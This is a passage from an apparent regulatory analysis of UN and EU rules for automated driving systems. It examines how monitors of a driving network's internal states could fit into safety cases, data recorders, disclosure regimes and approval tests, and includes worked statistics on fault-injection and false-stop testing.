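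The regulation is likely to enter into force at the end of January 2027. The formal notice to the treaty's members (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July. Under that notice, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* and Autonomous Vehicle International both incorrectly put entry into force about a month after the vote, but the notice itself is dated more than a month after the vote. A member can also accept the regulation but postpone applying it.

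The vote was enough to establish the GTR. The GTR has no legal force in any country until that country adopts it, and a member that cannot adopt it must tell WP.29 why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

### What manufacturers have to do

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

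A manufacturer must first run a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls risk. It covers the automated driving system (ADS) from development to use on the road, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under paragraph 8.1.5.1 of the regulation, the approval authority verifies that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of an ADS throughout its life and sets out who is responsible for safety. For a monitor of internal states, the most important procedure would be retesting after every update to the driving network, so that no new network is released with an untested probe.

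The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. It must describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the ADS may operate, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. An approval authority reviews the case under the regulation, but the GTR allows a country to appoint another assessor.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley. Credibility would be harder to show for an internal-state monitor than for one that reads speeds and distances. A simulator can reproduce the motion of a braking lorry accurately while its rendered images produce activations that real camera images never would. The manufacturer would therefore have to compare both the car's behaviour and the network's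 internal states in simulation with those on the road.

An ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance on paragraph 3.2.3(b), in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general, technology-neutral standard of comparison. A manufacturer may build a model of a reference driver, compare behaviours or combine methods, as long as it explains its choice. The rules set no numerical limits on performance, but they require that the ADS's driving behaviour not cause a collision and that the ADS reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. A monitor therefore helps meet these requirements only through its effect on how the ADS drives. For example, a careful driver slows down when low sun hides the road, and a monitor that detects the loss of vision could help an ADS do the same.

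After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists the system failures to report: a loss of redundancy, a reduced ability to perform the whole driving task, a hardware failure that compromises this ability, and a loss of computing capacity. A network that misreads the scene without any technical fault would count only as a reduced ability to perform the driving task, and might not count at all if the problem lasts only a second.

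Regulators are also looking for warning signs that precede crashes. The European Commission tested two simple measures on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These scores are not comparable with those of the probes described earlier, because the task is different. But a car can compute both measures without reading the network's activations, so anyone who proposes reporting an internal signal should have to show that it adds information these measures don't provide.

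### Failures, permitted conditions and fallback

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of the regulation comes closest to requiring a monitor. It concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", which have no distinct meanings according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The document's proposed explanation covers any failure in the ADS's ability to drive within its ODD, including warnings from other systems in the car, faults that trigger no warning but that a driver would notice, and faults within the ADS itself. The first kind probably includes a tyre-pressure warning, and the second a car that pulls to one side.

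An ADS can respond only to failures it has detected, so the paragraph implies some form of self-monitoring. On a broad reading, a masked failure in the driving network is a fault within the ADS. Suppose a failure was visible in the internal state two seconds before the car left its lane, but was visible elsewhere only when it was too late to respond. An authority could argue that the manufacturer had to monitor the internal state, because nothing else would have met the requirement. But nobody has shown that such failures are common. The manufacturer could also cite the audit by Advani and colleagues, in which a monitor of outputs and motion performed as well without internal states as with them.

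Paragraph 6.1.4.2 could also be read more narrowly. If "faults" means only broken components, the paragraph excludes the hazards covered by ISO 21448, such as a working network that fails to detect a pedestrian. The proposed explanation supports the broader reading because it refers to any failure in the ability to drive.

The car also has to recognise when it is leaving the ODD. A novelty score is not well suited to this because the ODD and the training data have different boundaries. For example, a person lying in the road is novel even on a motorway where the ADS is allowed to drive, while a road just outside the permitted area may look exactly like those in training. A map or an ordinary sensor can check most ODD limits more directly, including location, speed, darkness and rain. An internal signal could help with conditions that are hard to measure from outside the network, such as whether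 spray has made the camera image useless to it.

If an ADS can't continue, it falls back to a mitigated risk condition, usually a stop in a place that limits the danger. Canada has proposed naming the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British discussion paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, ODD exits and failed handovers to a user as reasons for falling back. An alarm from an internal-state monitor would presumably count as a fault.

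These monitors have short lead times. Liang and colleagues' probe gave about a second's warning on average, too little for a handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want to amend paragraph 4.1.6.2 of the GTR for systems that rely on a user as a fallback. Under their proposal, the car would go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there was not enough time for a handover, so that control never passes to an unprepared person. The rules would then state clearly what an ADS should do with one second's warning.

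Many details of fallback remain unsettled. In April 2026, experts from the drafting group recommended postponing the explanation of paragraph 7.3.1.14 to the next phase of work, because the group had not fully explored how different kinds of ADS would carry out a fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In its paper, the UK asks how to define a mitigated risk condition, and what the car must do and record after reaching one. The UK has also found requirements in sections 6 and 7 of the regulation that have no matching assessment provision in section 8. A duty to handle internal faults would have little effect if authorities had no instructions for checking it.

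### Three routes to a legal role for internal signals

A manufacturer can already use an internal signal as evidence in its safety case. The drawback is that its cars are then held to what the safety case says. Guidance that the drafters discussed in July 2026 treats a fallback as failed if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes. A company that promised a stop after every internal alarm would therefore take on an obligation on the road that a competitor without that promise would not have.

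The company that holds the approval may also lack access to the network. The UK and its approval authority are considering whether a supplier could obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments when several car makers use the same system, but their paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as possible problems. A car maker that buys a finished driving network would struggle to build a probe for it unless the supplier provided the activations.

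The second route is the guidance and interpretation document, GRVA/2026/24. Its drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes in the summer of 2026. WP.29 was due to consider the revised version in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document explains the requirements and gives examples of evidence but creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It could therefore mention internal monitoring as one way of meeting paragraph 6.1.4.2, but not require it.

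If the guidance merely mentioned that some manufacturers compare monitors with and without internal states, an assessor who read it might ask the next applicant for the same comparison. Guidance is also quicker to change than a regulation. The drafters have already proposed adding references to technical standards on safety indicators and data loggers, and they could add a reference to methods for testing monitors in the same way.

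Only an amendment could create a binding duty. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a new working group has a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with draft texts due by January 2028 and final texts by January 2029. The group decides by consensus, and its proposals must be "performance based and technology neutral". A rule that set a required level of self-monitoring would fit that mandate, but one that named a particular layer or type of activation would conflict with it.

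Such a rule might come up in a discussion that Japan opened in October 2026, when it proposed examining end-to-end systems. Japan said that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. The governments and companies that responded largely agreed that Regulation No. 185 already suits end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. They also considered explainability and the analysis of causes important, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan now wants to discuss whether to amend the regulation or revise the guidance. End-to-end systems are on the agenda of the working group's first meeting, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

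However, explaining a system's decisions and warning of its failures are different aims. An internal record that helps an investigator work out why a car turned left may be useless as an alarm, and a probe can give reliable alarms even if nobody understands what it responds to. An amendment written for accident analysis would therefore not necessarily produce a better runtime monitor.

The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through company procedures instead. A manufacturer would have an AI management system covering its data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. The proposal would avoid AI tests for each product and renewed approval after each model update. It could require a company to have a process for monitoring its networks but let the company choose which signals to monitor.

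### Prescribing a signal or a result

The strongest practical argument for neutral rules is that networks change faster than regulations. In a single release, openpilot replaced its recurrent state with a short history of feature vectors, which would have made a rule requiring manufacturers to monitor the recurrent state inapplicable. Final amendments are due in 2029, so to write rules tied to a particular design, the drafters would have to guess what networks will look like several years from now.

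Activations also have no fixed scale. If an engineer multiplies all the weights and offsets of a ReLU layer by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but every activation in the first layer becomes ten times as large. A legal limit of 5 for a certain activation, for example, would therefore be meaningless. A novelty score that divides each activation by its spread in training would stay the same. But a rule using that score would have to specify the layer, the training data and how to compute the score, and it would apply only to networks with a comparable layer.

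Prescribing a signal could even do harm. A manufacturer might train its network to keep the signal low without making the car safer, and engineers might neglect a better monitor because the law required a different one. There is also little evidence for any particular signal, since nobody has yet run the audit's comparison in closed loop.

On the other hand, results are hard to observe because dangerous failures of a good ADS are so rare that an authority can't measure their rate before approval. A safety case also lets each manufacturer choose its own evidence, so two companies could both claim effective self-monitoring based on tests that nobody can compare. A common signal would make comparison easier and give authorities something to examine before people get hurt. It would also make manufacturers less tempted to avoid collecting data that might later count against them.

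A regulation could provide most of these benefits without specifying which activation to monitor. It could require each manufacturer to report what share of failures its self-monitoring detects, how long before the failure it detects them, and how many false alarms it raises per hour. The manufacturer could use internal states, a second sensor or checks on the planned path. Such a rule would be performance based and technology neutral, and it would favour internal monitoring wherever that works better than the alternatives. On present evidence, an amendment should aim for this rather than prescribe a signal, although regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

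### How countries would apply the rules

The EU already has its own regulation for approving fully automated vehicles. According to EUR-Lex, it requires a safety management system, sets criteria for judging the safety concept and virtual tests, and specifies the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into its type-approval system soon after adoption.

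The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles mostly to type-approval law, so its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to an ADS covered by that law. The European Commission must still take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The requirements include automatic logging, human oversight and robustness, so they could eventually influence what the EU requires cars to record or monitor. ERTICO notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force. Manufacturers may need to check whether it changes the 2024 arrangement.

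Japan uses type approval and belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so it can apply Regulation No. 185 directly. It also leads the work on end-to-end systems, so it will probably handle any proposal on internal signals. The UK can apply the regulation too. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a separate authorisation of a vehicle as self-driving, which gives British authorities a second opportunity to ask how an ADS monitors itself.

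The United States does not have to adopt the GTR, and Sidley considers it almost certain that it will not. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. A measurable limit on missed failures or false alarms would meet that requirement better if NHTSA had a reliable test for it. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until the end of July 2027 on topics including safety cases and data monitoring. American manufacturers will therefore decide for themselves whether to use internal signals, unless they also want to sell in a country that requires type approval.

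China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Such a national rule can be stricter than the GTR and does not need the consensus of the UN working group, so a government could prescribe an internal signal in its own rules first.

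## The data recorder and what manufacturers would disclose

After a crash, an investigator can find out whether a monitor raised an alarm only if the car recorded it. The UN rules of June 2026 require an ADS to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs when the system was active and what happened. Published descriptions of the DSSAD list events, vehicle motion, sensor information and camera images, but not the network's internal states. Recording an internal signal would take little storage, but making it meaningful to outsiders without disclosing the network is harder.

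### What the recorder stores

The data recorder provisions are in annex 8 of Regulation No. 185 and annex 6 of GTR No. 26. They grew out of guidance that WP.29 endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD): Guidance document* (2025). The recorder logs when certain events occur, such as the ADS switching on or off, leaving its ODD or beginning a fallback. After a trigger such as a collision, it also saves a time series of measurements, including the car's motion and sensor information, according to the same document.

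*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advice that the British transport consultancy TRL gave before the rules were final, also lists severe system failures and fallbacks that the system starts itself. If an internal-state monitor makes the car fall back, the recorder should log the fallback but might not log the alarm that caused it.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that camera images are mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A recorder can save the seconds before a crash because it constantly overwrites a temporary memory and keeps the contents when a trigger occurs. The probes described earlier predict failures two or three seconds ahead, so seven seconds would cover their warnings and some ordinary driving for comparison. The engineering body SAE International had recommended less in *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which found no evidence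 that more than five seconds of data before the event would change any crash analysis and recommended at most 250 milliseconds of impact and rollover data after a crash.

The car has to store these recordings for much longer than the period they cover. A paper by two industry bodies refers to storing time-series data over several months, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). In February 2026, the drafting group on recorders had not decided whether storage should be fire-resistant, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

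The rules protect the data against unauthorised access and manipulation, as Sidley notes, but are less clear about who may access it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, objected that the draft GTR opened the data to "authorized entities" without defining them or naming the legal process they must follow. It also objected that some of the data, including locations, would be available through the car's infotainment screen. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters planned to explain the term "readily accessible" in guidance.

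### Detected objects and near misses

The European Commission was already submitting papers on recording objects in 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In February 2026, the Commission joined Germany, the Netherlands and the UK in a proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of recorded data (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD*, 2026). The drafting group approved a definition that month.

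A detected object, such as "cyclist, 14 metres ahead, moving left", is an output of the perception system, not an internal state. The International Telecommunication Union's safety data protocol also covers the outputs and outcomes of automated driving rather than internal states. It saves storage by recording the perception system's outputs in a standard format (ITU, 2022).

If the network misses a stationary lorry, the lorry will be absent from the object list. An investigator who sees the lorry in the images can tell that detection failed, but not whether the network's internal state contained any trace of it. An object's presence in the list also doesn't prove that the planner took it into account. openpilot 0.11, for instance, displays lane lines that it doesn't use for driving. Some end-to-end networks may produce no object list. In March 2025, the Commission submitted a separate paper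 on recording for end-to-end systems.

The Commission also wanted the car to record near misses. In November 2025, it proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, had filed a joint position on such a trigger a few days earlier. SAE then sent advice on thresholds, and in December the Commission proposed two versions of the measure, "Euclidean" and "predicted" (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*).

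The threshold is difficult to set because ordinary driving can also produce short times to collision. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, and stops two metres behind a queue. At speed $v$ the gap is $2 + v^2/5$ metres, so the time to collision is

$$\frac{2}{v} + \frac{v}{5}.$$

It falls to 1.26 seconds when the car is travelling at 3.2 metres per second, about running speed. A trigger at 1.5 seconds would record this stop and many others like it, unless the rule excluded low speeds.

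CLEPA and OICA made a similar argument about lorries and buses in May 2026, telling the drafters that a trigger based on sudden deceleration is too sensitive if the vehicle has to store recordings for months. They also said that triggers based on the vehicle's last stop or its safety systems do not reliably indicate a crash, and favoured an airbag signal or a new independent trigger alongside "Detected Collision". The industry had less success with the event data recorder, the separate crash recorder in ordinary cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators secured ten samples a second instead of two, despite industry objections to the burden. A car travelling at 30 metres per second is therefore sampled every three metres instead of every 15.

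The 2026 rules seem not to include the time-to-collision trigger. In March 2026, the drafting group was leaving near misses to the second phase of its work and wanted to clarify what recording them would contribute to safety. Proposed amendments from that phase are due by the end of October 2027, and final ones a year later (GlobalAutoRegs).

Such a trigger would also miss some of the most informative events. If the ADS doesn't detect a cyclist, it can't measure the gap the trigger depends on, so a near miss isn't recorded. An internal-state monitor might help, since RiskMonitor-T flagged many dangerous plans involving undetected road users. But its alarms would currently make a poor trigger, because even at RiskMonitor-G's stricter setting, false alarms alone would produce 30 fourteen-second recordings an hour, covering nearly 12 per cent of driving time.

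### The cost of storing an internal signal

A vector of 512 numbers, the size of VAD's planning state or openpilot's former recurrent state, takes 1,024 bytes at two bytes per number, or about 20 kilobytes a second at 20 frames a second. The table compares this data rate with those of other signals at the same precision and frame rate. The larger state in the table is the size of the smallest grid Hu tested. The video figure assumes one camera and compression to four megabits a second.

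| Signal | Per second | Per hour | Per 14-second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor score | 40 bytes | 144 kB | 560 bytes |
| Vector of 512 numbers | 20 kB | 74 MB | 287 kB |
| State of 37,000 numbers | 1.5 MB | 5.3 GB | 21 MB |
| Compressed video | 500 kB | 1.8 GB | 7 MB |

For recordings around a crash, the 512-number vector would add about 4 per cent to the storage that one camera needs, so storage is a weak objection to keeping it. Data volume is a stronger objection to continuous collection. A manufacturer would receive 7.4 terabytes a day if 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day and sent every vector, compared with 14 gigabytes if they sent only scores.

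An investigator with the network could instead recompute the internal state from the recorded images. The result is exact only if the recorder keeps every input as the network received it, which compressed video doesn't do. If the network is recurrent, the recorder must also save the recurrent state from the start of the recording. In the old openpilot design, that state is one vector of about a kilobyte.

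### Why a vector needs its network

A stored vector has no labels to show what each number represents. In the toy network described earlier, the head multiplies the first number by ten to get the steering angle and ignores the second. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network and the two numbers swap roles. A situation that the old version represented as (0.1, 5.0), with a steering angle of one degree and a suspicious second number, is now represented as (5.0, 0.1). A monitor that raises an alarm when the second number exceeds 1 would not raise one for the new vector. If an investigator mistakenly ran the old vector through the new head, they would get a steering angle of 50 degrees.

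The units in a 512-unit layer can be rearranged, along with their connections, in a vast number of ways without changing the network's outputs, and training does not favor any one arrangement. Retraining can also spread information over more or fewer units, as He and colleagues observed in networks whose accuracy stayed the same. Even a small update can shift the averages and spreads on which a novelty score depends.

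A usable recording would therefore have to identify the exact network version, the layer and the time of the camera frame. The manufacturer would also have to keep every released version, with its monitor and training statistics, for as long as anyone might need to examine a recording. UN rules on software updates may solve part of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification in September 2026. An identifier that changes with every new set of network weights would let an investigator match a recorded vector to the network version that produced it.

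### Specifying the signal before the car exists

A recorder can store an internal signal only if some component delivers it. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can agree on such signals while they are still choosing the sensors, computers and software connections. The process comes from a German research project with four prototype vehicles, where it was often unclear who needed what information about a signal.

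The process begins with a description of the system, its uses and a preliminary architecture. Safety engineers work down from hazards to the quantities the car should measure, while specialists in each function work up from the ways that function can fail. System architects contribute their knowledge of how the parts connect. A coordinator brings these groups together, documents their decisions and repeats the process as the design changes.

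In one example, an automated vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing. Safety engineers want to know the probability that it will miss a pedestrian, but no car can measure this directly while driving. Perception specialists may offer substitutes, such as the network's estimated uncertainty. One way to estimate it is to run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Time of day, weather and speed can also serve as indicators because they affect how well the network detects pedestrians.

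The process ends with a defined interface for each indicator, which normally covers the data exchanged, their meaning and their timing. For an internal-state monitor, the interface might specify a score from 0 to 1 that represents the chance of a collision within two seconds, calculated for a particular camera frame and delivered within 50 milliseconds. A recorder or an authority could use that score without knowing which network layer it came from.

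Schubert and colleagues tested the process on a research project, not a production car, and do not report how much it improved monitoring. They focus on cars built from separate software services. A car maker that buys a finished end-to-end network would have to agree on the interface with its supplier and write it into the contract before delivery.

### Existing duties to share data

Manufacturers already have to share some data about automated driving, but mainly about what happened on the road. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires reports on vehicles in use. UN rules in force in the EU require ordinary crash recorders to record the failure when a sensor has stopped working (EUR-Lex). It would not count as such a failure if the sensor worked but the network misread its images.

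In Great Britain, the DSSAD can help determine who is liable. TRL explains that if it shows the ADS was driving, the company authorised to answer for the system is responsible, not the person on board. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification* recommends that in-use monitoring combine lagging measures, such as collisions, with leading measures that reveal risk earlier. A monitor score could be a leading measure, but the recommendation does not by itself oblige anyone to supply one.

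The United States requires incident reports for both ADS and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting these reports for three more years, with streamlined requirements focused on safety-critical information. The Alliance wants any reporting under the GTR to use the US thresholds. It complains that the UN threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy.

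Two Chinese standards and research bodies presented the status of China's vehicle data security standard to the UN working party in May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists their paper as relevant to both the DSSAD and access to vehicle data, so a manufacturer may have to reconcile demands to share recordings and demands to protect them.

### Five levels of disclosure

The comparison in this table and the paragraphs after it is analysis. It does not come from the UN rules or from a proposal by any government or company.

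| Disclosed | Approval authority | Crash investigator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm flag | How often cars raise alarms, if they count them on all drives | Whether an alarm came before the crash and the car responded | How alarm rates vary with weather or place |
| Monitor score | Whether the threshold is sensible | Whether the score rose or stayed just below the threshold | How well scores predict failures, given the outcomes |
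| Monitor's design and validation results | Whether the tests support the safety case | How much weight one alarm deserves | Whether the test method was sound |
| Raw internal vectors | Little without specialists and the network version | Possibly, whether the network had registered a missed object | Whether a different probe would do better |
| The network | How it behaves in the authority's own test scenes | What happens in a replay with one detail changed | Almost everything except how the manufacturer trained it |

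An alarm flag exposes almost no trade secrets, but it is easy to misread. The useless monitor described earlier, which flags 5 per cent of frames at random, would almost certainly flag at least one of the 140 frames in the seven seconds before a crash. A lawyer could then truthfully tell a court that the monitor had raised an alarm before the crash, even though the alarm was random. The Alliance fears this sort of use, and argues that safety cases and DSSAD data, combined with American litigants' broad power to demand documents, would create an unprecedented legal burden. A manufacturer might even leave out a monitor to avoid creating such evidence. Publishing the false-positive rate with the flag would make the flag harder to misrepresent.

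A score reveals more than a flag about how the alarm developed, but still little about the network. The main security risk would come from live access, because an attacker could adjust a misleading road marking until the score stayed low. Allowing access only after the event avoids this. Both flags and scores carry times and perhaps places, so they can reveal someone's journeys even without images.

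The monitor's design and test results are more commercially sensitive. They can show rivals which failures the manufacturer worries about and which layers it found useful. They could also help an attacker find changes that do not set off the monitor, such as those smaller than the $\Delta$ in Cheng's robust version. The Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and assurance that knowledge of one company's system will not influence the assessment of another's. These conditions are reasonable and would still let an authority examine the full results.

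Raw vectors reveal much more. A rival that obtained millions of them with the matching planned paths could train its own network to imitate the original. Someone who also had the network could try to reconstruct parts of the camera images, including people and places, so the vectors need the same privacy protection as video. The added loss of privacy is small for a crash recording, because the DSSAD stores images anyway, but it could be considerable for everyday driving.

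The network itself is usually the manufacturer's most valuable secret. comma.ai publishes its networks and remains in business, but Sato and colleagues used openpilot to develop their road attack. Instead of disclosing its network, a manufacturer could run the authority's test scenes on its own computers and return the outputs and scores. The authority would need to check that this network matches the one in the cars, for instance by comparing the two files' cryptographic fingerprints.

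For approval and most crash investigations, the best trade-off is to disclose the monitor's scores with its validation results. Together they show how the monitor behaved and how far to trust it, while taking little storage and revealing few trade secrets. Raw vectors are worth requesting mainly for an independent test of incremental value, which could be done on the manufacturer's premises.

Such a test also needs recordings of normal driving, because a monitor's false alarm rate cannot be measured from crash recordings alone. A regulator could ask for short recordings at random moments, with the drivers' consent. If 10,000 cars each saved one 14-second recording a month, the recordings would total about 39 hours, and the 512-number vectors would fill less than three gigabytes.

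## Which approval tests would need revision

Current approval tests mostly measure how the car moves, so a car with a masked failure passes as long as the failure does not affect the steering or brakes during the test. Some of these tests would need only better logging to assess a monitor as well, but tests of faults, false alarms and simulation tools would need new methods.

### What the existing tests judge

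*UN Regulation No. 157* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. On a test track, the car must keep to its lane, avoid a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and cope with one that cuts in. It must not brake at more than 5 metres per second squared for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. The approval authority chooses the exact speeds and distances, but the pass criteria come only from the regulation's technical requirements.

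One track test requires data beyond the car's movements. Testers check how far away the sensing system detects a motorcycle or a pedestrian, so they need some readout of what it has detected. But a detection is an output, and no track test checks whether the network's internal state was normal. The second number in the toy network could be stuck at 5.0 but affect the steering only on bends sharper than any on the track. The car would then pass a five-minute lane-keeping test at 20 frames a second even though all 6,000 internal states were abnormal.

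The authority then tests the car in traffic, typically for five hours in heavy congestion and ten in free-flowing traffic. The minimum log has 13 channels, including the car's acceleration and its distance from the vehicle ahead. UNECE also requires testers to log any other channel the system generates if the authority considers it necessary for the evaluation. An authority could therefore already ask for a monitor's score, but it could not use this provision to make a manufacturer build a monitor.

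For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. It says a system "shall be designed to" do something, rather than "shall" do it, when an assessor can verify the requirement more easily from the design than from a drive. That wording would suit a requirement to monitor the network, because masked failures may never occur in a short test. Since the driver remains responsible, a test of such a monitor would have to measure whether its warnings leave the driver enough time to react.

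*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. Its tests resemble those of No. 157 but add junctions, cyclists and parking. It also requires the ADS to diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still perform the whole driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Testers cover a sensor, disconnect a sensor, put low-contrast objects in the car's path and disable one of the vehicle's systems.

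These parking tests come closest to testing a monitor, but the car passes if it reacts safely, regardless of what triggered the reaction. The changes proposed below do not come from the regulations. They are this report's own analysis, except where a named study proposes them.

### Sensor blockage and cut-ins

A revised blockage test would log when the tester covers the sensor, when the monitor raises an alarm and when the car starts to brake. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 8.7 metres. An alarm that comes a second late adds 8.3 metres.

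Motorway speeds leave less time. No. 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres for a system that drives at 130 kilometres an hour. Braking from that speed at 5 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres, which leaves about 20 metres, or 0.54 seconds, for everything that happens before full braking. The log would show how much of this time the monitor uses.

A simple brightness check can detect a covered lens. Fog, spray and low sun degrade the image to varying degrees, and the strongest degradation does not always cause the largest error. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) blended clear images from the CARLA simulator with degraded images from the same camera positions. They found that a steering network would pass a test that used only the original clear and degraded images, even though its worst error occurred at an intermediate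 strength. A blockage test should therefore include several strengths of degradation.

Ghalan and colleagues propose adding formal verification to such tests. Their method uses the network's trained weights to calculate limits that the steering cannot exceed at any strength between the two images. In principle, the same calculation could show that a monitor's score stays above its alarm threshold whenever fog exceeds a certain thickness. But the method requires access to the weights, and the networks they verified had at most about 102,000 ReLU units and controlled only steering.

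For cut-ins, the EU rules define which collisions the car must avoid. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the car's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the time it needs to start braking and $\tau$ the time it needs to reach full braking. For a car with belted passengers, these values are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 kilometres an hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds.

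In the hardest cut-in where the car is still required to avoid a collision, an alarm more than 0.1 seconds after the cut-in comes too late. This requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, so the monitor may have as little as 0.82 seconds to raise an alarm after the vehicle becomes visible. Logging the time of each alarm would show whether the monitor is fast enough.

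The log alone does not show whether an alarm was correct. If the network detects the other vehicle and the car brakes in time, there was no failure to warn about. The authority must also test some cut-ins where no car could avoid a collision, and an alarm there may reflect the other driver's behaviour instead of a fault in the network. Testers should count an alarm as correct only if the network, with the monitor's response switched off, would have failed a test that a properly working system would pass.

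### Disturbing the network from inside

Both No. 157 and the EU rules already include fault-injection tests. Testers send false signals to imitate a failure inside one of the car's units, then check how the system reacts. Under No. 157, the authority must do this for at least one unit but may not test several simultaneous failures, a ban the EU rules do not contain. An authority applying No. 157 therefore could not disable the driving network and a separate monitoring unit at once, even though a common cause might disable both on the road.

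To test an internal-state monitor, a tester would change values inside the network while it drives in a closed-loop simulator. In the toy network, the tester could set the second number to 5.0. An alarm is then correct only if the network later uses that number. The tester can check this by running each case first with the monitor's response switched off, to see whether the car fails, and then with it on, to see whether the response prevents the failure.

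If the monitor detects all 29 harmful disturbances in a test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 90 per cent of disturbances of that kind, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. To support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent at the same confidence, the monitor must detect 59 disturbances without a miss.

These figures apply only to the kind of disturbance tested. Random noise in all 512 numbers of a planning state may be easy to detect and unlike the effect of glare. A more realistic method would be to record internal states while a real car drives into low sun, then insert them into the simulated drive. The tester should choose the disturbances after the manufacturer submits the monitor, so the manufacturer cannot train it on the same cases.

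### How many hours show that false stops are rare

Long drives in normal traffic would measure false alarms. Suppose an authority wants evidence that a monitor causes fewer than one false stop per 1,000 hours. If false stops occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when $\lambda$ is one per 1,000 hours, so

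$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx 2{,}996 \text{ hours}.$$

Under No. 157, a road test can end after 16 hours once it has covered all the mandatory situations. If there are no false stops in those 16 hours, the test shows only that the false-stop rate is below 187 per 1,000 hours, or about one every five hours, with the same confidence.

Requiring 3,000 hours without a false stop would also reject many good systems. The table shows how the chance of passing changes if the authority allows a few false stops in a longer test. Passing the test in any row gives 95 per cent confidence that the false-stop rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

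| False stops allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of one per 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 75% |
| 3 | 7,754 | 93% |

A hundred cars could complete the shortest test in 30 hours each, but if they all drove on the same motorway in sunshine, the test would provide little evidence about rain or city streets. The drives should therefore cover the whole ODD, and the authority should set separate limits for conditions in which false stops are especially likely.

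During these drives, the monitor can log when it would have stopped the car, which is safer for other traffic than actually stopping it. No. 157 allows testers to activate additional monitoring functions during the road test, as long as they leave the driving system unchanged.

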